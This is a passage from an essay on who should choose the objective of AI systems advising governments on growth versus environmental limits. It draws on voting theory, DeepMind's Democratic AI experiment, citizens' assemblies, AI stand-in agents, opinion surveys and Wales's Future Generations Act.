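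Users may not notice a model's influence. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their budgets moved towards the model's leaning even when that conflicted with their own politics, and most were unaware of the bias. If officials in several ministries used similar models, their budgets could move in the same direction, and each ministry might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

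## Who could decide the objective, and by what procedure

If ministries want to keep a shared model's leanings from influencing their budgets, someone has to specify its objective. AI developers, experts, elected governments, the public in a direct vote, or international bodies could do this. All of them already make some decisions of this kind, but each option has a serious drawback.

### The candidates

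Developers know best how their systems behave and can often correct a fault quickly. They also already have a lot of control. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of people make many of the important choices in building an AI system, including what data it learns from and what score it is trained to raise. But nobody elected these people, and their companies profit from the result. A developer whose model advised 30 finance ministries would be choosing for 30 countries with different needs. Published rules on neutrality don't solve this problem, because developers write those rules too.

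Experts can work out which policies would breach a planetary boundary or how many jobs a tax would eliminate, and they don't have to win elections. But they can't determine from facts alone how much a species is worth. Stern and Nordhaus were both distinguished economists, and the choice between their ethical assumptions changed the recommended carbon tax about tenfold.

An elected government can put the objective into law and pay for policies to pursue it, and voters can remove the government if they dislike the results. Its main weakness is short-term thinking, which is also why many countries leave interest rates to central banks. A government may also represent a smaller share of voters than its share of seats suggests. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 63 per cent of the seats with 34 per cent of the vote.

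In a referendum, the people who will live with the objective choose it themselves. Switzerland held one in February 2025 on a limit much like the Doughnut's ecological ceiling. According to the Swiss government's *Environmental Responsibility Initiative*, the proposal would have given the country ten years to bring the environmental impact of its consumption within planetary boundaries, in proportion to its share of the world's population. Swissinfo's *Swiss voters reject green overhaul of economy* reports that 69.8 per cent voted no on a turnout of about 38 per cent, so roughly a quarter of eligible voters rejected the proposal. Le News (2025) reports that many people worried about jobs, prosperity and the competitiveness of Swiss companies. The main objection to referendums is that voters can only accept or reject what someone else has drafted, so the result doesn't show how many Swiss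 voters opposed the limits themselves and how many opposed only the deadline.

International bodies could consider people whom a national objective leaves out, including people abroad harmed by a country's emissions. They could also reassure each government that its rivals would accept the same limits. However, only states vote in these bodies, and an agreement that nearly every state must accept is likely to be weak or vague. GlobeScan's *Public Opinion Is Moving beyond Growth at Any Cost* (2026) mentions that more than 150 governments approved a report in February by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, which warned that GDP-focused growth had fuelled the loss of wildlife. Approving the report did not oblige any of them to change a policy.

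### Experts or the people affected

Any body that makes the final decision could defer to experts (an epistocratic approach) or to the people affected (a democratic one). Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the arguments for both in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*.

Democratic approaches to choosing the objective start from moral uncertainty. Reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, how much they matter, and whether such questions have a single right answer. Nobody can prove that a particular balance between income and nature is correct, so a government cannot justify imposing one on those grounds. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. Democratic approaches try to fill it with a political justification, arguing that the objective is acceptable because the people subject to it had a say in choosing it.

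A simpler argument for democracy is that it leads to better decisions. People may know more than experts about what is good for them, and experts may have biases that harm groups they don't belong to. Steingrüber and Baum reply that supporters of democracy would have to show that voters are less biased, and explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

Supporters of democracy also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two options, independently of the others, a majority of three voters is right 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority of 101 is right just 2 per cent of the time. Voters who all consulted the same AI would not meet the theorem's condition of independence. The theorem could also apply to experts voting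 among themselves, so it does not favour democracy over rule by experts. It also assumes that there is a right answer, and it is in doubt whether the choice of objective has one.

Outcomes alone may therefore not be a reason to prefer democracy. Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in the argument that people can be coerced through an AI's values. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, whoever set its rules is restricting what the user can do through the AI. This isn't coercion if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, but it may be if that assistant is the only practical way to buy food.

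By this test, an AI that sets taxes is a much more serious problem than most consumer products, because a resident who dislikes its objective cannot choose another tax authority. An AI adviser whose proposals a parliament can reject does not coerce anyone directly. But voters would have less real choice if every party relied on the same adviser.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that even if an AI's values did coerce people, democracy would not necessarily be the remedy. Experts could prevent some coercion by making sure people always had several AI systems with different values to choose from. They could also use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule, which the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend, weights each moral view by how likely it is to be right. The scores below are invented.

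| | View that favours growth (60% likely) | View that puts nature first (40% likely) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth plan | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Emissions cap | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |

The rule selects the cap, even though the view that favours growth is more likely to be right, because the growth plan is a disaster according to the other view. Someone still has to choose the probabilities and put the two moral views on the same scale, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

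Democratic procedures need justifying too. Someone has to decide who votes, how to count the votes and what makes a discussion fair, and voting on those rules would itself require rules. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. They also warn that people who disagree deeply may agree only on something too vague to guide an AI. Everyone might accept "prosperity within limits", for example, but the official who turned that phrase into numbers would be making the real choice.

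Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and favour hybrids and safeguards against AI monopolies and systems with overly similar values. They divide the work into identifying the relevant considerations, judging how strong each one is, and combining them. For instance, people could name the considerations, and experts could add any they had missed. For a national objective, experts might estimate the losses each limit would cause, and the public or its representatives might decide which losses to accept.

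The Swiss vote suggests how much it could matter who decides. Swissinfo's *Post-vote survey* found that 42 per cent of graduates supported the proposal, compared with only 22 per cent of people with an apprenticeship or business diploma. A panel of graduates would have been much more sympathetic to the limits than the country was, but would still have rejected them.

### A vote on three aims

Letting people vote does not guarantee a coherent answer. Imagine three voters who rank growth, health and sustainability.

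| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Growth | Health | Sustainability |
| Tom | Health | Sustainability | Growth |
| Leila | Sustainability | Growth | Health |

Suppose Maria, Tom and Leila vote on which aim to give an AI. Maria and Leila prefer growth to health, Maria and Tom prefer health to sustainability, and Tom and Leila prefer sustainability to growth. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever aim the AI receives, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

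In a knockout vote, whoever sets the order can decide the result. For example, if most voters prefer growth to health, most prefer health to sustainability, and most prefer sustainability to growth, then sustainability wins when the first vote is between growth and health, but growth wins when the first vote is between health and sustainability.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), which its author revised in December 2025, sets out the conditions that a method of combining people's rankings might have to meet:

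- It works for any rankings people might have.
- It always produces an overall ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

With three or more options, no method meets all of these conditions. Some people conclude that "the will of the people" is an illusion. Others answer that the conditions are too strict and let the method use too little information, and there are several ways around them.

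One way to avoid voting cycles is to ask a question whose answers lie along a line. Suppose three voters choose how much weight the environment should have, and each likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. If their ideal weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the median of 0.3 beats any other weight in a majority vote. The median is also hard to manipulate. If the voter who wants 0.6 claims to want 1, the median is still 0.3, whereas the average would rise from 0.37 to 0.5. This method works for one quantity at a time, but cycles can return when people vote on several weights together.

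Discussion can help if it leads people to place the options along the same line, even if they still disagree about which is best. The Encyclopedia cites evidence that this sometimes happens in organised public discussions.

Voters could also score the options using the Borda count, where a first choice might earn three points, a second choice two and a third choice one. Maria, Tom and Leila's rankings would produce a three-way tie, but larger groups often produce a winner. The method breaks the condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. People can exploit this by ranking a strong rival last, and Borda reportedly told critics that he meant the method for honest people.

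Grades carry more information than ranks. Suppose the voters grade the aims as follows, without changing their order of preference.

| | Maria | Tom | Leila | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Health | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| Sustainability | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent | Acceptable |

Health wins because it has the highest median grade. Comparing median grades assumes that people mean roughly the same thing by "good". Adding up how strongly people feel relies on the even bolder assumption that strength of feeling can be compared between people.

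A single expert or an AI could face the same cycle as a group of voters. If three policies rank differently on income, health and environment, combining those rankings can leave each policy beaten by another. Using a weighted score avoids the cycle, but it requires the assumption that a point of income is comparable with a point of health.

### Voting on what the AI maximises

In a position paper on Social Environment Design, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose that people vote on an AI policymaker's objective, whereas in most elections they choose representatives or policies. The AI then designs policies to achieve the objective, a simulated population responds, and the cycle repeats with a new vote. Their three example objectives are the total of everyone's welfare, its geometric mean, and the welfare of the worst-off person. If one policy gives three people 12, 6 and 3 units of welfare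 and another gives each of them 5, the first scores higher on the total and the geometric mean, while the second scores higher on the welfare of the worst-off.

Zhang and colleagues' example is a game in which players pick apples and an AI taxes the harvest and shares out the revenue. If players strip an area bare, apples never grow there again. The AI's objective combines the total harvest with the smallest individual harvest, giving more weight to the total when players are more selfish on average. The researchers released the software but reported no experimental results.

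This design could undermine sustainability because the AI maximises the objective only for the current voting round, and neither part of the objective counts the apples left for later rounds. Maximising it could therefore mean letting players strip the orchard just before the next vote. Zhang and colleagues leave longer-term objectives to future work.

Bachmann and colleagues apply voting theory to the whole process of building an AI, starting with whether to use AI at all. To choose a few indicators from a long list, they suggest voting methods that give groups fair representation. If 100 voters are choosing five indicators, and 60 want growth indicators while 40 want environmental ones, a simple majority could choose five growth indicators, while a proportional method would choose three growth indicators and two environmental ones. For numerical limits, such as a maximum level of emissions,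 they suggest methods based on the median. They know of no research on choosing the indicators and the limits together, which a country adopting something like the Doughnut would have to do.

Bachmann and colleagues also propose tests of whether an AI takes people's preferences into account. One is to run the system with and without those preferences and compare the results. The system fails if everyone prefers the result produced without them. Another is to check that nobody does worse by taking part than by staying away. Bachmann and colleagues have not tried these tests on a working system, and they leave open who should count as a stakeholder.

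### DeepMind's investment game

An earlier experiment let people vote on an AI's policy after playing a game under it. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at DeepMind trained an AI to share out money in a way that players would vote for. In each round, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. One player always received ten coins, and the other three received between two and ten each. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a referee then divided it among the players. If the referee split it equally, a player got back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so each player had a reason to let the others contribute.

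Koster and colleagues first trained simulated players to imitate people, then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most simulated votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final, paid set of rounds.

| Rival way of sharing the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
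| In proportion to the coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings | 57.2% |
| Decisions by human referees whom the researchers had trained and paid for each vote | 63.3% |

The AI's rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their own coins they put in, so a poor player who gave two coins out of two did well. It paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. When the players' starting coins were most unequal, however, it won 47.4 per cent of the votes against the third rule in the table, so voters showed no clear preference between the two.

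The experiment showed that a vote can serve as an AI's objective, without its designers choosing a definition of fairness in advance. The game was much simpler than national policy. It lasted less than half an hour, the players soon saw the results of each rule, and nobody outside the group gained or lost. A country that trained an AI to win votes might get policies that pleased voters by shifting burdens onto people who could not vote. Koster and colleagues recognise a related danger, that a majority could use such a system against a minority. They suggest building in protections like those minorities have in law, and reject the idea of an "AI government" that sets policy without people.

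### Citizens' assemblies and AI stand-ins

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of ordinary people time to study a question. In 2019 and 2020, France brought together 150 people, mostly selected by lot, to propose socially fair ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. Over several months of meetings, they heard from experts and approved 149 proposals. They rejected a 28-hour working week, a measure many supporters of degrowth would welcome. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but he turned down three immediately, and the government and parliament weakened others.

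The members of an assembly can learn more than most voters have time to, and they don't need to win re-election. But the other 67 million people in France had not chosen them and could not remove them. The government had also fixed the emissions target before the assembly met, so the members chose only how to reach it. An assembly on an AI's objective would need a more open question, such as what the country should be willing to give up for cleaner air.

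An assembly takes months, and officials might have hundreds of smaller choices to make about an AI's objective. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could stand in for people. Each agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Each agent speaks once per round, and another AI then revises the draft policy.

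At first the agents wrote policies in ordinary language, and in all 1,000 discussions they agreed at the earliest opportunity. The researchers therefore had them divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead, so that more for one meant less for another. Agents discussing growth and sustainability might likewise agree quickly on a statement that favours both, and disagree only once they had to decide how much weight to give each.

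In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting budgets for AI safety and rated their satisfaction out of 10.

| Procedure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Taking part in a discussion with four AI agents that represented simulated people | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent to the discussion | 6.9 |
| Being interviewed by a single AI that then wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that, on a separate questionnaire, agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation. On the simple ratings in the table, agents closed only about half of the gap. People rated sending an agent about as fair as taking part themselves. They generally thought their agents represented them accurately, though one participant felt theirs had been "steamrolled". Taking part directly changed people's own views slightly more than sending an agent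 did, which matters if discussion is partly meant to help people learn.

In almost 6,000 discussions on behalf of simulated people, some agents had more influence than others. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote at greater length, cooperated less, asked for specific amounts or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those running on four rival models, while agents running on Mistral Large had less. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, might therefore get more than their share. About 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend public participation, not to replace it. They didn't test discussions among several people, or any question about economic growth.

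### What people say when asked to choose

Opinion surveys are a cheaper way to find out what people want, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The Quality of Government Institute's *Protecting environment vs economic growth (%)* gives the wording of two statements from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. The first prioritizes the environment "even if it causes slower economic growth and some loss of jobs". The second prioritizes growth and creating jobs, even if the environment suffers to some extent.

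According to VoxDash's *Protecting environment vs. Economic growth*, 50.2 per cent of survey respondents chose the environment and 46.1 per cent chose growth and jobs in the early 2010s, compared with 50.4 and 42.9 per cent in the 1990s. The two rounds covered different sets of countries, so they don't establish a trend. Answers also differ widely between countries. In the 2017–2022 round, Vietnam was among the countries most in favour of the environment, while more people chose growth in Lebanon and Argentina, according to Statista's *Earth or Economy*.

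The wording ties growth to jobs, so someone who wants secure work but doesn't care about GDP has to choose the growth statement or accept "some loss of jobs". A supporter of green growth, who expects both growth and environmental protection, has no suitable answer.

GlobeScan's surveys offer a third answer, that both should have equal priority. On average across 15 countries, 48 per cent of people chose it in 2025, up from 16 per cent in 2017. GlobeScan interprets this as a global rethink, but it carried out the 2017 survey in person and by telephone and the 2025 survey online. The share rose from 1 to 47 per cent in Britain and from 3 to 50 per cent in the United States. Changes that large suggest that the two surveys may have presented the third answer differently, so the change in method could explain much of the rise.

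"Equal priority" is also little help to someone setting an AI's objective. It could mean equal weights, minimum standards for both, or a belief that the two never conflict. Wonneberger, Azrout and colleagues (2025), in *Mutually Reinforcing or Excluding*, surveyed 1,863 Dutch adults about that belief, using statements such as "Economic growth always harms the environment". The average was 3.74 on a scale from 1 (incompatible) to 7 (compatible), just below the midpoint. People who felt more threatened by climate change saw more conflict, and those who were more optimistic about the economy saw less.

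When a survey asks people about their priorities, their answers can reflect what they expect to happen as well as what they value. Two people who care equally about forests may answer differently because one expects clean technology to protect the forests. A better survey would ask about specific trade-offs, such as how much extra people would pay for heating to cut emissions by a given amount.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Drews, Antal and van den Bergh (2018), in *Challenges in Assessing Public Opinion on Economic Growth Versus Environment*, suggest that politicians support growth almost unanimously partly because they assume the public agrees. The Swiss result suggests that it would be the opposite mistake to treat concern for the environment as consent to a strict limit.

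### People and animals without a vote

Even a perfect survey of citizens would leave out many people the objective affects, such as people abroad who are harmed by the country's emissions but cannot vote there. An objective can still count the harm to them. Under President Obama, the US government included damage worldwide when it estimated the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $50. The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States, which reduced the estimate to about $7 at the same discount rate. An AI assessing a new power station would therefore weigh the same emissions very differently depending on which rule it followed.

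Animals cannot take part in any procedure, so people have to speak for them. In Britain, a 2022 law created the Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy affects animals' welfare. Ministers must respond to Parliament within three months but don't have to change the policy. An AI's objective could include animals directly, but someone would have to decide how to weigh, for example, a hen's suffering against the price of eggs.

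Future people cannot speak for themselves, and those who claim to represent them disagree about what they should inherit. Cowen would want to leave them much richer, while supporters of the Doughnut would prioritize a stable climate. Giving future generations a representative therefore does not settle what the representative should ask for.

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 aims to put sustainable development at the centre of public decisions and sets seven national goals (Senedd, the Welsh parliament, *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*). A national conversation in 2014 called "The Wales We Want" informed the law, according to The Good Lobby (2026). The goals include a prosperous Wales, a healthier Wales and a globally responsible Wales, so they cover growth, health and some of the harm done abroad, but the law does not assign them weights. A Future Generations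 Commissioner advises public bodies and reviews their work.

In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport. The commissioner of the time had opposed the road, but a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford thought it cost too much, and also said that he gave more weight than the inspector to its harm to the environment. He and the inspector had the same evidence, and the law let an elected politician decide how to weigh it.

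In March 2026 a Senedd committee concluded that the Future Generations Act was falling short. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports that few people knew about the Act, public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking, and the Act lacked the power to hold them to account. The committee wanted the next government to reform it before the 2030 election. The Caerphilly Observer reports that Mick Antoniw, a former minister who had examined the original bill, told the committee that the bill had at first been about sustainability, but that "no one could actually define what they meant" by the word.

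An AI could check every Welsh budget against the seven goals in the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which might make the goals harder for public bodies to ignore. But the Act sets no weights or thresholds for the goals, so either officials or the AI would have to choose them, and the Act would still not oblige anyone to follow the result.

### Changing the objective later

Any objective will need revising as evidence improves, people's values change and mistakes come to light. If it is too easy to change, a government can relax an emissions limit just before an election, and companies will hesitate to build a heating network that takes 30 years to pay for itself. But making it too hard to change imposes one generation's views on the next.

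In Wales, only legislation can change the seven goals, because they are in the Act, but each new government sets its own objectives for meeting them. Ministers must also publish a report on future trends within 12 months of an election, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026). In the *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025), the commissioner also asked politicians to set out a 50-year vision alongside their five-year promises, though voters could reject that vision at later elections.

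A government could divide responsibility for an AI's objective in a similar way.

| Part | Who could change it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Basic goals and protected rights | Parliament, perhaps after a citizens' assembly or referendum | Rarely |
| Weights and thresholds | The government, with parliament's approval | After each election |
| Indicators | An independent statistical office | On a fixed timetable |
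| The underlying AI model | The ministry, after repeating its tests | Whenever the developer updates it |

The last row matters because an update can change how a model fills the gaps in its written objective, even if the wording stays the same. A ministry could keep using the old version until it had compared both versions' advice on the same bills.

As another safeguard, Zhang and colleagues' general framework limits how far policy can move between one vote and the next. If a fuel tax could change by no more than 5p a year, a new majority would need four years to raise it by 20p, and voters could stop the increase partway. But the limit would also slow the response to an emergency, or to the discovery that the existing tax was doing serious harm.

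Parliament could also let a simple majority tighten limits on irreversible damage, such as the loss of a species, but require a two-thirds majority to loosen them. Supporters of growth could fairly object that this gives their opponents a permanent advantage. As a compromise, the two-thirds requirement could expire after ten years unless parliament renewed it by a simple majority.
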